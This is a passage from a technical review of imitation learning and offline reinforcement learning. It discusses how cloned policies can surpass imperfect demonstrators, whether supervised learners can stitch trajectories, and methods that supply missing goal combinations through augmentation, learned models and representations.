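| Demonstrators' choices | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=0.5$ | $\tau=0.25$ | $\tau$ near 0 |
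|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60%, four different errors at 10% each | 60% | 90% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Right 30%, ten different errors at 7% each | 30% | 65% | 97% | 100% |
| Right 40%, one shared error at 60% | 40% | 31% | 16% | 0% |

A low-temperature policy picks the demonstrators' most common move, so it can be perfect even when they are wrong 70% of the time, as long as the right move is more common than any single wrong one. The third group is right more often than the second, but its low-temperature policy is always wrong because its most common move is a wrong one. More data from the same people would only reinforce the error.

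In the chess experiment described in the first section, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 surpassed those players at a temperature near zero, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not. Zhang and colleagues took the training games from about a billion human games on the website Lichess. Each model received the moves and the final result as text, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers rated each model over 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

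Most of the gain came from a few positions. In the first model's games, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2 percentage points per move on average, from 38% to 40%, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and that they blunder in different ways.

To test whether a lack of diversity explained the third model's failure, the researchers measured the entropy of the recorded moves in common positions, which is high when players choose many different moves. Entropy fell as the rating limit rose. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000. This is plausible, but three datasets are weak evidence for it. Entropy is also high when players choose among several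 equally good moves, so it can't show directly whether they made different errors or the same ones.

After about the fifteenth move, most positions occur only once in the data, so the model cannot find the most common move in a position just by counting. It has to treat similar positions alike and pool the moves that different players made in them. The improvement therefore depends on generalisation as well as on the temperature.

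### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Abreu and colleagues divide transcendence into three modes, according to what the experts share with each other and with the test. They tested each mode in the fictional world described in the first section, and scored the models on completing facts about that world.

In **skill denoising**, the model in effect takes a vote among experts who write about the same questions and make independent errors. In the experiment, each expert held a random wrong belief about every fact they didn't know. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model was more than 80% accurate at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as the experts.

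**Skill selection** can work even when experts' errors aren't independent, but only if experts write mostly about what they know. The experimenters controlled this with a parameter $\alpha$. An expert with accuracy $s$ on a topic wrote about each fact in it with probability $\alpha s+(1-\alpha)$. Suppose one expert in a hundred knows a topic perfectly and the others know nothing about it. At $\alpha=1$, only the knowledgeable expert writes about it. At $\alpha=0.8$, the other 99 contribute about 20 wrong statements for each right one. A model can still recover the right answer if those wrong statements differ from one another, but not if they repeat a common misconception.

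The models' accuracy rose with $\alpha$, as predicted. However, the wrong beliefs were again random substitutions, so the experiment is stronger evidence that specialisation helps than that it overcomes a misconception that everyone else shares.

**Skill generalisation** means answering questions that no single expert could answer, such as one that needs a fact from each of two experts. A model might manage this because training may favour simpler solutions, and learning single facts and a rule for combining them is simpler than memorising every two-step answer. With 1,000 entities and 20 relations, for example, there are up to 20,000 single facts but up to 400,000 two-step answers.

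In practice the tendency was weak. The 34% accuracy reported in the first section required 80,000 examples of two-step facts that a single expert knew, and accuracy rose steadily with the number of such examples. Rephrasing the single facts raised accuracy to 37%, while rephrasing the two-step examples made no difference. So the model needed training on many combinations before it began to form new ones. Writing out the intermediate fact, as language models do in reasoning traces, helped more.

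### Demonstrators of mixed skill

Shared errors would defeat voting in many real datasets, but a learner can sometimes use who made them. In *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), each demonstrator $i$ supplies a mixture of good and bad behaviour,

$$\rho_i(s,a)=\alpha_i\,\rho^*(s,a)+(1-\alpha_i)\,\rho^{\text{sub}}(s,a),$$

where $\rho^*$ and $\rho^{\text{sub}}$ are the distributions of state–action pairs under an optimal policy and a common suboptimal one. The expertise levels $\alpha_i$ are unknown. If two demonstrators have levels of 0.9 and 0.1 and supply equal amounts of data, the first contributes nine times as many of the good pairs. A classifier that predicts who produced a pair therefore also carries information about its quality. The method starts from random guesses at the expertise levels, fits a quality score through this classifier, re-estimates the levels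 from the scores, and repeats.

Swapping the two policies and replacing every $\alpha_i$ with $1-\alpha_i$ leaves the formula unchanged, so the method can separate two kinds of behaviour, but the data don't determine which is better. Pan and colleagues resolve this by asking an expert to check five state–action pairs, and report that checking only one works about as well.

The score then becomes the reward for online reinforcement learning, and training continues to refine it. In the harder of two tests, six simulated demonstrators acted optimally only 5% to 15% of the time. On a four-legged robot, the demonstrations had an average return of 1,816, plain cloning reached 1,473, and the new method reached 5,932. An imitation method given only the truly optimal pairs reached 5,542 on that robot, but it outperformed the new method on the simulated cheetah, with 9,194 against 7,335.

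The gain came from combining an inferred objective with new interaction. Interaction also improved the objective: the share of pairs scored as optimal that were in fact optimal rose from between 43% and 79%, depending on the task, to at least 88%. The main comparison does not include cloning only the high-scoring pairs, which would show how much the score contributes by itself. Since the score measures resemblance to the best behaviour in the data, it provides little incentive to go beyond that behaviour.

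The same limit is explicit in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which works entirely offline. It starts with a small set of expert demonstrations and a larger mixed set. Hand-written rules describe each recorded action in words, covering the progress of the task, the quality of the action and the correction it needs. A language model learns to predict these descriptions from states and actions, and the policy's loss includes the term

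$$\big[\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}(\pi)-\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}(\pi_E)\big]_+,$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$ is the error in predicting the expert's description from the policy's action or from the expert's own. The term is zero once the policy does as well as the expert $\pi_E$. Yang and colleagues report better results than earlier imitation and offline reinforcement learning methods on eight control tasks. The gain comes from an objective, but people supplied it through the rules and the choice of experts. It helps a policy to avoid the faults in the mixed data, and gives it no incentive to surpass the expert.

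### Demonstrators limited by their equipment

Some demonstrators know what to do, but their controls prevent them from showing it. A joystick may move only one axis of a robot arm at a time, so even an expert's movements are slow and disjointed. Voting can't help, because the joystick limits everyone in the same way. In *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) infer a reward that depends only on progress towards the goal, not on the actions. A network learns to assign a demonstrated state $s_t$ the value $\delta^{T-t}$, where $T-t$ is the number of steps left and $\delta$ is a constant below 1. The reward for a step is the increase in this value.

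Earlier versions of this idea trained the network to give a value of zero to every state from the learner's own attempts, which penalised shortcuts. The new method instead finds two states in an attempt whose values the network predicts with confidence, and interpolates the values of the states between them. Suppose the learner takes only 4 steps to get from a state 20 demonstrator steps from the goal to one 10 demonstrator steps away. The state halfway through those 4 steps then counts as 15 demonstrator steps away, so the shortcut earns reward for rapid progress.

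In a small grid world, the demonstrator moved only along the edges, but the learner could also move diagonally. Only the new method found the diagonal route. On a real robot arm, a policy trained in simulation picked up and placed an object in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for cloning. The inferred objective favoured the faster movement, and the policy found it through new interaction. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a task with a clear goal state.

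An objective for exploration can come from outside the demonstrations. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) add two bonuses to an imitation reward. One rewards states and actions that the learner has rarely tried. The other rewards transitions that a model trained on the demonstrations predicts badly, so the best policy under the combined objective differs from the demonstrator's by design. They report beyond-expert performance on Atari games and simulated robots. This result depends on new interaction and on novelty being useful in those tasks. They note that curiosity can also lead a learner to optimise something the demonstrations don't imply.

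When slowness is the demonstrations' only fault, a robot can improve on them without an inferred reward or further training attempts. *SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) clones slow demonstrations and runs the resulting policy faster. At higher speed, the robot follows its commands less accurately and drifts into states that the data don't contain. SAIL therefore learns the positions the robot actually reached in the demonstrations, which depend less on the original controller than the commands do, and tracks them with a more precise controller. It slows down for delicate movements such as grasping. It also uses guidance to keep each new plan consistent with the last, but switches the guidance off when the robot has strayed too far from its planned position.

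In simulation, the system completed tasks up to four times as fast as the demonstrations. On six of seven real-robot tasks, with ten trials each, it had higher throughput than a simple speed-up. In packing chicken, for example, it succeeded nine times and the simple speed-up four. It succeeded in only 40% of trials at stacking cups and 30% at folding cloth. Its largest gain in speed on a real robot, about 3.3 times, was for wiping a board, but it succeeded seven times at that task, compared with nine for the simple speed-up.

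This gain came from a preference for speed that the engineers built into the execution. Most of the system's components reduce the need for generalisation by keeping the robot near states in the clone's training data. The system can shorten the time a demonstrated movement takes, but the robot will still follow any detour the demonstrator took.

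## Can a supervised learner join pieces of different trajectories?

Value-based learners can stitch, as in the route map example. Researchers disagree about whether a learner that only predicts recorded actions can too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the usual view that weak stitching is Decision Transformer's central limitation. But Chen and colleagues saw new paths in their graph experiment, and Emmons and colleagues' goal-conditioned network scored slightly higher than conservative Q-learning in mazes meant to require stitching. Researchers disagree partly because they use "stitching" for several different abilities.

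### Three abilities with one name

Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, distinguish three abilities associated with joining pieces of different trajectories. The first is using data efficiently: if a short route occurs only a few times in the data, backups can find more examples of it by combining pieces of other trajectories. The second is evaluating policies other than the one that produced the data, which allows several steps of improvement. Q-learning can do this, unlike one-step methods such as success conditioning. The third is getting from one state to another when no trajectory contains both. Recording more data may not help with this, because the demonstrators may never make that trip.

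A method can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, bootstrapped evaluation of the behaviour policy connects trajectories but doesn't take several steps of improvement, so it gave the road from A to B a value of only 0.5.

In *OGBench*, a benchmark for reaching goals from fixed data, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) call connecting states from different trajectories "goal stitching". They point out that it matters even if every demonstration is optimal. For example, two optimal demonstrations that each move one object don't show how to move both.

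### Combinatorial generalisation

Ghugare and colleagues study the ability to connect states that never occur together, and define it as a kind of generalisation. Suppose several demonstrators, indexed by $h$, each follow their own policy $\pi_h$, and the records don't say who produced which trajectory. Plain cloning on the pooled data learns

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\sum_h p(h\mid s)\,\pi_h(a\mid s),$$

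where $p(h\mid s)$ is the probability that a recorded visit to $s$ came from demonstrator $h$. The pooled policy visits each state as often as the demonstrators do on average. But from any particular state it may go on to different places, because it in effect draws a new demonstrator at every step, whereas a real trajectory has the same demonstrator throughout.

Outcome-conditioned cloning trains on pairs of a state and a later goal from the same trajectory. The test uses pairs that the pooled policy could produce. If $f(s,g)$ is the learner's success rate at reaching $g$ from $s$, combinatorial generalisation concerns the difference

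$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\beta,\;g\sim p_\beta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[f(s,g)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{h,\;s\sim d_h,\;g\sim p_h(\cdot\mid s)}\big[f(s,g)\big],$$

where $d$ describes how often a policy visits each state and $p(\cdot\mid s)$ where it goes afterwards. A learner that generalises in this sense does about as well on the first set of pairs as on the second.

The two sets can differ with only five states. One demonstrator starts in state 2 and moves up to 3 and then up to 5. The other starts in state 1 and moves right to 3 and then right to 4. States 4 and 5 are terminal, and each demonstrator supplies half the data. At 3, the pooled policy moves up or right with equal probability, so if it starts in 2 it ends in 4 half the time. In the recorded trajectories, the pair (2, 4) has probability 0 however much data is collected, because only the first demonstrator visits 2 and that demonstrator always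 ends in 5.

This is the route map without F, where D is state 1, A is state 2, B is state 3, E is state 4, and C is state 5. Backups can propagate from state 4 to 3 to 2. The usual guarantees for supervised learning apply only to test cases from the same distribution as the training cases, so they do not cover the pair (2, 4).

A network could still succeed, because it has to output some action and may output the correct one. Two simple rules fit the data equally well. One is to always move up in state 2, which is correct for goal 4. The other is to always move right when the goal is 4, which is wrong in state 2. Ghugare and colleagues trained Decision Transformer on a small task of this kind with ten different random seeds. Three runs succeeded and seven failed. The successful runs had learned to ignore the goal in the starting state, and the failed runs had learned to ignore the state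 when the goal was the distant one.

They then varied the demonstrators' behaviour so that the right action in the starting state depended on the goal, and all ten runs failed. In a seven-state version, all ten runs succeeded before the same change and none did after it. So the earlier successes came from a shortcut that happened to give the right answer.

### What the maze benchmarks tested

In a larger test, Ghugare and colleagues trained Decision Transformer and RvS, the plain network of Emmons and colleagues, to reach goals in six simulated mazes, three for a ball and three for a four-legged robot. Decision Transformer received a goal in place of its usual return. Each data-collecting policy kept to its own region of the maze, with only small overlaps, and the test trips went from one region to another. Both methods struggled, though they sometimes succeeded. In the ball mazes, ten times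 as much data hardly improved Decision Transformer, and adding layers had no effect. Both methods improved on five of the six mazes when the researchers added training goals from neighbouring trajectories, so the networks could evidently represent better behaviour but had lacked the examples to learn it.

The researchers had to collect new data because the existing datasets didn't test this ability. In D4RL's maze datasets, most of the start and goal pairs used in the test also appear together in the same training trajectory. The recorded agent also tends to move in the same direction each time it passes through a given place. Along the top row of the smallest maze, for example, it always moves right. A policy can therefore often pick the correct action without using the goal.

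So although the value-based methods did better than plain cloning on AntMaze in the earlier comparisons, they may have done so by finding good routes among many poor ones, or by improving repeatedly, rather than by connecting states that no trajectory connects. For the same reason, the good score of Emmons and colleagues' goal-conditioned network isn't evidence that it can stitch.

Results from Park and colleagues support this reading. They tested contrastive RL, which learns to distinguish states that followed an action from states drawn at random. The method uses the learned output as a Monte Carlo estimate of the chance of reaching a goal, then takes one step of policy improvement, so it never explicitly joins trajectories. On D4RL's two large ant-maze datasets, contrastive RL scored 79 and 74, while implicit Q-learning scored 64 and 55.

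OGBench's own mazes come with both long trajectories and short ones that cover at most four maze cells. With the short ones, a learner may have to combine as many as eight to finish a test. These are the success rates in percent:

| Maze | Training trajectories | Goal-conditioned cloning | Contrastive RL | Implicit Q-learning | Hierarchical implicit Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | long | 29 | 95 | 71 | 96 |
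| Ant, medium | short | 45 | 53 | 29 | 94 |
| Ant, large | long | 24 | 83 | 34 | 91 |
| Ant, large | short | 3 | 11 | 7 | 67 |
| Humanoid, medium | long | 8 | 60 | 27 | 89 |
| Humanoid, medium | short | 29 | 36 | 12 | 88 |

When the trajectories became short, contrastive RL lost 72 points in the large ant maze, while the hierarchical method lost 24. The hierarchical method uses bootstrapped values to choose both a nearby subgoal and an action towards it. Park and colleagues conclude that methods that fit optimal values are better at joining pieces of different trajectories than methods that fit the values of the recorded behaviour.

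The table only partly supports them. Ordinary implicit Q-learning also fits optimal values, and with short trajectories it did worse than contrastive RL in all three mazes. It was clearly better only when the agent was a simple point mass, scoring 21% and 31% in the medium and large mazes while contrastive RL scored about zero. These results suggest that choosing subgoals makes a large difference and that backups alone are often not enough for legged robots, though they don't show that backups are useless there.

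Cloning also had some success. In the medium mazes it did better with short trajectories than with long ones. When the input was camera images of the ant, its success rate was 67% with short trajectories, compared with 11% with long ones.

### When trajectories never cross

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, question whether backups are what joins trajectories. Trajectories rarely cross in high-dimensional state spaces, though they often do in low-dimensional ones. If no two trajectories share a state, backups can join them only if the network treats similar states alike, and that generalisation might also let a Monte Carlo learner join them.

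Stitching can be exact or generalised. In exact stitching, one trajectory runs from the start $s$ to a waypoint $w$, and another runs from $w$ to the goal $g$. In generalised stitching, one trajectory runs from $s$ to $w'$ and another runs from a different waypoint $w''$ to $g$, but no single waypoint has both a trajectory from $s$ and a trajectory to $g$.

An evaluation is closed if the agent can carry out every solution without leaving the states in the training data, and open if efficient solutions are likely to pass through new states. Failure in an open evaluation may show only that the network handles unfamiliar inputs badly.

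Their test world is a small grid on which an agent picks up boxes and puts them down on targets. It has no walls, and the agent can't get stuck. There are two main tasks:

- In **Quarters**, training starts with all boxes in one quarter of the grid and asks the agent to move them to an adjacent quarter. The test asks for the diagonally opposite quarter. Two adjacent moves would do it, so this is exact stitching.
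- In **Few-to-Many**, some boxes already stand on their targets during training, and in the test none do. Bortkiewicz and colleagues class this as generalised stitching because no training task starts with every box out of place. It is closed, because the targets are part of the goal and not of the state, so each arrangement of boxes is familiar by itself.

With several boxes, Quarters is an open evaluation. The agent may carry one box towards the far quarter while the others are still in the intermediate quarter, an arrangement that never occurred in training.

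In Quarters, a deep Q-network with temporal-difference updates was almost perfect with one box, in both training and the test. Two Monte Carlo methods, contrastive RL and C-learning (which also learns by classifying future states), already had a large gap between training and test. The Q-network did steadily worse as the number of boxes grew, and its success rate in the test was 0% with four boxes. The researchers looked at the runs and found more and more failures in arrangements the agent had never seen.

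In Few-to-Many, the Monte Carlo methods could stitch. Contrastive RL did well on moving four boxes after training on tasks that required moving only three. In another comparison, agents trained to move two boxes while a third was already in place, and were then tested on moving all three. Temporal-difference Q-learning had almost no gap between training and test performance, and the gap was fairly small for contrastive RL and both versions of C-learning. Only the Monte Carlo version of Q-learning did badly, and the researchers attribute this mainly to poor exploration.

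Quarters is exact and mostly open, while Few-to-Many is generalised and closed, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the kind of join from the effect of unfamiliar states. The one-box version of Quarters is the clearest case because a single box can't form an unfamiliar arrangement. In that version, the temporal-difference method succeeded and the Monte Carlo methods mostly failed, as the conventional view predicts.

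Few-to-Many may also be easier than it sounds, because a network that has learned to carry a misplaced box to an empty target can repeat this whether two or three boxes are out of place. This generalisation is useful, but it depends on the boxes being interchangeable, and a maze has no such structure.

### Larger networks

Bortkiewicz and colleagues then enlarged the value network from two layers of 256 units to eight layers of 1,024. In the three-box version of Few-to-Many, this raised test success and narrowed the gap for both temporal-difference and Monte Carlo methods. They conclude that network size matters more for stitching than the choice between the two methods.

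They took the larger design from *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang and Bortkiewicz, 2025), which reports that networks of up to 1,024 layers improved the performance of contrastive RL by a factor of 2 to 50 on simulated walking and manipulation. Those agents explored from scratch, without demonstrations, so the gains include better exploration and we can't tell from them how much better the agents stitched.

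The conclusion about size is based on the closed task. The scaling experiment didn't include Quarters, where temporal-difference learning had its clearest advantage, so we don't know whether a larger Monte Carlo network would close that gap too.

### How far the two findings conflict

Ghugare and colleagues found that adding layers to Decision Transformer didn't help, while Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that enlarging a Monte Carlo value network helped a great deal. Decision Transformer predicts which action a demonstrator took. The value network estimates what each action leads to, and the agent then compares the actions. Both learn from observed outcomes without bootstrapping, but only the value network lets the agent prefer an action because of its consequences.

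The data also differed. Ghugare and colleagues used fixed datasets, whereas the grid agents collected 500 million transitions of their own. A five-by-five grid has only 2,300 possible arrangements of three boxes, so the agents could see each one many times. An exploring agent can also lift a box off its target, and relabelling might then turn that attempt into an example of moving three boxes, the combination the training tasks were meant to leave out. Bortkiewicz and colleagues name exploration and data collection as subjects for further work.

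So the conflict is smaller than it looks. The grid experiments show that a learner can solve new combinations of familiar states and goals without explicit backups, but they give only indirect evidence about what a cloned policy can do with a fixed dataset.

### From short trips to long ones

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, try to say when such generalisation should work. A policy has horizon generalisation if learning to reach all nearby goals makes it able to reach distant ones. They connect this with a property they call planning invariance, which holds if the policy takes the same action for a distant goal as for a waypoint on the way:

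$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\pi(a\mid s,w),\qquad w=\mathrm{Plan}(s,g).$$

On the map, the data show how to get from A to B, but contain no example of a request to go from A to E. A planning-invariant policy would treat that request as a request to go to B, and so take the right road.

The proof repeatedly doubles the distance over which the policy is optimal. Suppose actions have deterministic effects and the policy is optimal for every pair of states less than a distance $c$ apart. A goal up to $2c$ away has a waypoint less than $c$ from the current state, and the policy takes the same action for the goal as for the waypoint, so it is optimal up to $2c$. Repeating this step extends the range to $4c$, $8c$ and so on.

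The theorem covers policies that choose the action leaving the smallest distance to the goal, where the distance obeys the triangle inequality but may depend on direction (a quasimetric). It also assumes that the policy can reach nearby goals from every state. Planning invariance alone is not enough, because a random policy is perfectly planning-invariant (it ignores the goal) but still fails to reach the goal.

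Real networks lose something at each doubling. If success is certain up to some initial distance and then falls by a factor $\eta$ whenever the distance doubles, the policy's total reach, in units of that distance, is at worst

$$1+\eta+2\eta^2+4\eta^3+\dots=1+\frac{\eta}{1-2\eta}\qquad\text{for }\eta<\tfrac12,$$

and unlimited for $\eta\ge\tfrac12$. With $\eta=0.1$ it is only 1.125. "Unlimited" is a generous word, though. At $\eta=0.5$, the policy reaches a goal eight times as far away as the initial distance only one time in eight.

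In a simple navigation task with short training trajectories, Myers and colleagues measured $\eta$ at about 0.5 for contrastive RL with an ordinary distance, and about 0.8 for a method with a quasimetric network. At 0.8, success on the goal eight times as far away would be 51%. The quasimetric network also generalised better with a simulated humanoid and an ant in a winding maze. No method generalised perfectly with an ant trained on goals up to 10 metres away.

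In the box-moving grid, by contrast, Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that a quasimetric network learned more slowly and had a wider gap than contrastive RL. They suggest that the network adds unnecessary complexity because getting from one arrangement to another takes as many steps as getting back. This symmetry may be part of the explanation, but it is unlikely to be all of it, since walking across a floor is roughly symmetrical too.

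The requirement of success on nearby goals can be hard to meet. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, tested policies with a perfect planner that always supplied a nearby subgoal on the best route. The policies differed in how far ahead their training goals lay. On four simulated manipulation tasks, cloned policies trained on distant goals were much worse at reaching nearby ones. The decline was smaller for policies trained with reinforcement learning objectives.

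The explanation is that a distant goal contains less information about the next action. Zhou and colleagues prove that, if the data come from a policy that depends only on the current state,

$$I(A_t;S_{t+k}\mid S_t)\ \ge\ I(A_t;S_{t+k'}\mid S_t)\qquad\text{for }k'>k,$$

where $I$ is the information that the later state provides about the action once the current state is known. The loss comes from trajectories that merge. If a robot can move three objects in any of six orders, all six end in the same arrangement, and that arrangement doesn't indicate which object came first. Mistakes that the demonstrator later corrects have the same effect.

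A cloned network then gains little from using the goal. Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly small changes in each input altered the action, and found that training on distant goals made the action more sensitive to the state and less sensitive to the goal, even when the goal was close. The failed runs in the altered five-state task may have failed for a similar reason, since a policy can't follow a new combination if it has learned to ignore half of it. This may also partly explain why OGBench's clones did better in the medium mazes with short trajectories.

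The mix of goals matters as well as their distance. Policies could still do well with some distant goals, provided that nearby goals remained common, but adding unrelated states as goals harmed every method.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

A useful test would hold the policy and the dataset fixed and change only whether the learner learns about the future by bootstrapping. Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*. They trained the same kind of goal-conditioned clone on short point-maze trajectories, re-collected so that each ended when it reached its goal. Half of the training goals were states that actually came later in the trajectory, and the other half came from a generative model of future states.

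The model can learn from the states that actually followed, which is a Monte Carlo method, or it can bootstrap. A bootstrapped prediction can start on one trajectory and continue along another. On the map, it would predict that a driver who takes the road from A to B ends at E half the time. This gives the clone the missing example, in which the state is A, the goal is E and the action is to drive to B. The success rates, in percent, were:

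| Source of the extra goals | Medium maze | Large maze | Giant maze | Maze with random teleporters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 26 | 0 | 44 | 31 |
| Monte Carlo model | 70 | 28 | 0 | 48 | 37 |
| Bootstrapped model | 96 | 40 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Model combining both | 99 | 97 | 54 | 66 | 79 |

The combined model trains on real future states and bootstraps from a state several steps ahead instead of the next one. On the same data, contrastive RL averaged 4% and implicit Q-learning averaged 35%.

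Every row used the same cloning loss, so cloning itself doesn't prevent a policy from connecting trajectories. The policy needs examples of the connections, which bootstrapping provided here. The method takes no maximum over actions. Lawson and colleagues prove that, with exact predictions and only generated goals, it amounts to one step of improvement on the pooled behaviour policy. An explicit optimality objective therefore isn't necessary for this kind of stitching, though some form of backup may be.

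The comparison is imperfect because the models used different horizons, about 500 steps for the combined model and about 100 for the other two, which did worse with longer ones. Between the Monte Carlo and purely bootstrapped models, bootstrapping made a large difference only in the medium maze. In ant mazes with camera images, the Monte Carlo model reached 40%, the purely bootstrapped one 33%, and the combined one 56%. Each result also comes from only three training runs.

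The experiment does not test the effect of network size. Settling the matter would require a fixed dataset in which certain starts and goals never share a trajectory, and in which the right first action depends on both, so that neither shortcut from the five-state task works. A clone, a Monte Carlo value estimate and a bootstrapped value estimate would each be trained on it at sizes from small to very large, with policies derived from the two value estimates in the same way. The study would also need versions with and without shared waypoints, and tests both within and outside the recorded states.

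If a clone's success on the withheld pairs rose towards its success on familiar ones as the network grew, a larger network could replace the backup. If success on the withheld pairs stayed flat, the problem that Ghugare and colleagues found in small networks would persist in large ones. Networks that stitch and networks that don't can fit the recorded trips equally well, so size would help only if larger networks tended to treat B as the same junction whichever way the driver arrived.

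## Supplying the missing combinations through data, representations and planners

In the map example, a goal-conditioned clone lacks one training example, driving from A to B with E as the goal. Instead of relying on the network to generalise, researchers who want to keep supervised training can add the missing examples to the data, train the network to treat related goals alike, or join short plans at test time. These methods avoid the optimality equation, but each needs its own assumption, and some bring back part of the optimisation.

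### Goals from nearby trajectories

Ghugare and colleagues proposed temporal augmentation, which adds about five lines of code to an outcome-conditioned clone. Before training, the algorithm clusters all recorded states by distance. It then trains on the usual triples of state, action and goal, but sometimes changes the goal while keeping the action the same. To choose the new goal, it picks a random state from the original goal's cluster and takes a later state on that state's trajectory.

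The trip from A to C contains the example "at A, to reach B, drive to B". The trip from D also passes through B and later reaches E, so the swap produces the missing example, "at A, to reach E, drive to B".

*Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (Luo, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains from the augmentation on the three ball mazes of Ghugare and colleagues' stitching test. The plain RvS network's success rate rose from 17% to 97% in the smallest maze, from 1% to 55% in the middle one, and from 3% to 38% in the largest. The augmentation also helped on most tasks with camera images, even when it used a simple distance between images. In one of these tasks, two demonstrators had each collected one key, and the return requested in the test was 2, which neither had earned.

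The method assumes that it is easy to travel between nearby points, which is false when a wall separates them. Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, observed that a policy trained with the augmentation often tried to go through walls. Each swap also switches trajectories only once, so it supplies no direct examples of reaching goals that require several switches.

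Temporal augmentation has no optimality objective. A swapped example shows that an action can lead to a goal, but not that the action is a good way to get there. If another trip had gone straight from A to E, the clone would learn to take both roads, however long the one through B was.

### Rollouts from a learned model

In *Free from Bellman Completeness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) generate whole new trajectories instead. Their method, MBRCSL, uses supervised learning to clone the behaviour policy and to fit a model of how actions change the state. It then runs the clone inside the model, adds the simulated trajectories to the data, and trains a return-conditioned policy on the result.

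The clone draws each action afresh, so a quarter of the simulated trips from A go through B to E and earn a return of 1. Requesting a return of 1 at A then leads to B.

They motivate this with a theorem about network size. In a family of problems they construct, a two-layer policy network can represent the best policy with a fixed number of hidden units, but a two-layer Q-network that satisfies Bellman completeness needs a number that grows in proportion to the number of states. The Q-network needs more units because the first backup of an all-zero estimate is the reward function, which in these problems is far more jagged than the optimal values. The theorem favours return conditioning only if the data contain an optimal trajectory, which the rollouts are meant to supply.

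They also prove that return conditioning needs such help. For any method that uses only the current state and the return still to come, there is a deterministic problem in which the policy falls short of the best return by at least 1/2, even though the data include every action in every state. The return labels do not determine the individual rewards, so two problems with different rewards can produce identical training data.

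Zhou and colleagues report better results than earlier offline methods, with and without learned models, on several simulated robotics problems. The method now depends on an accurate model, and the good trajectory has to appear in its rollouts by chance. Searching in simulation takes less effort than recording more demonstrations, but the amount of search needed still grows exponentially with task length, which backups avoid.

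### Verified bridges in robot data

Simulating whole trajectories is hard when the state is a set of camera images. *Needlework* (Ren, Hou and Song, 2026) adds only short connections between observations the robot recorded. Its method, NEEDLE, looks for three kinds of connection: a shortcut past a detour within a successful demonstration, a link from one successful demonstration to a faster one, and a link from a failed attempt to a successful one.

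A diffusion model proposes several action sequences to get from a source observation to a target. A second network, the verifier, predicts whether each sequence reaches the target and after how many steps. Both networks can learn from any short stretch of recording, including failed attempts, because every stretch shows which actions connected two observations. The verifier also trains on false pairs, which keep the same actions but use a target that lies too far ahead or comes from another trajectory.

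Suppose the source is step $t$ of a successful demonstration of length $T_i$, and the target is step $t'$ of one of length $T_j$. A bridge of $\ell$ steps saves

$$\Delta=(T_i-t)-\big[\ell+(T_j-t')\big]$$

steps. If the first demonstration had 200 steps left, the second has 120 left and the bridge takes 16, the saving is 64. NEEDLE keeps a bridge between successful demonstrations only if it saves steps, and keeps at most one per source, the one with the shortest total path to success. It has no images for the middle of a bridge, so it pairs the new actions with the recorded observations leading up to it. The original demonstrations stay in the training data.

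In 50 trials per task on a real two-armed robot, the method's success rate was 24 percentage points higher than the best competing method's at folding a sweater and 18 points higher at racking dishes. The competing policies mostly failed by repeating a poor motion, such as folding and unfolding the same sleeve. On three simulated tasks with mediocre human demonstrations, the method beat an ordinary diffusion policy by an average of 8.4 points. On three tasks with near-optimal demonstrations, the gains were 0, 1 and 4 points, as expected if there was little left to recombine.

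When Ren and colleagues trained on the same number of bridges without verifying them, success on the hardest of the mediocre-data tasks fell from 53% to 20%. Even with the verifier, between 22% and 39% of accepted bridges, depending on the task, ended more than 5 cm from the target. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that short bridges may not be enough when the robot must keep contact with an object, rearrange it substantially or react to feedback along the way.

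Although NEEDLE's training is supervised, the method also optimises, because it chooses the bridge with the shortest total path. The remaining lengths come directly from the recordings, like Monte Carlo estimates, so NEEDLE chooses a bridge without accounting for further bridges that might shorten the rest of the route.

### Representations that reflect travel time

A clone could also succeed without the missing example if its network represented E and B similarly. This would build the planning invariance described earlier into the goal representation.

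Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, encourage this with an additional loss. Their method, BYOL-γ, trains an encoder $\phi$ and a predictor $\psi$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[f\big(\psi(\phi(s_t)),\,\bar\phi(s_{t+k})\big)\Big],\qquad k\sim\mathrm{Geom}(1-\gamma),$$

where $f$ measures the mismatch and $\bar\phi$ is the encoder held fixed as a target. The network predicts the representation of a state that really came $k$ steps later, with $k$ drawn at random so that near states are the most common targets. The policy receives $\phi(s)$ and $\phi(g)$ and still trains on the ordinary cloning loss.

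They relate this to the successor representation, a table of how often a policy visits each state after leaving another, with later visits counted less. They prove that, with a finite number of states, the method approximates this table if the encoder is linear and travel between states is equally likely in both directions, which it would not be on one-way streets.

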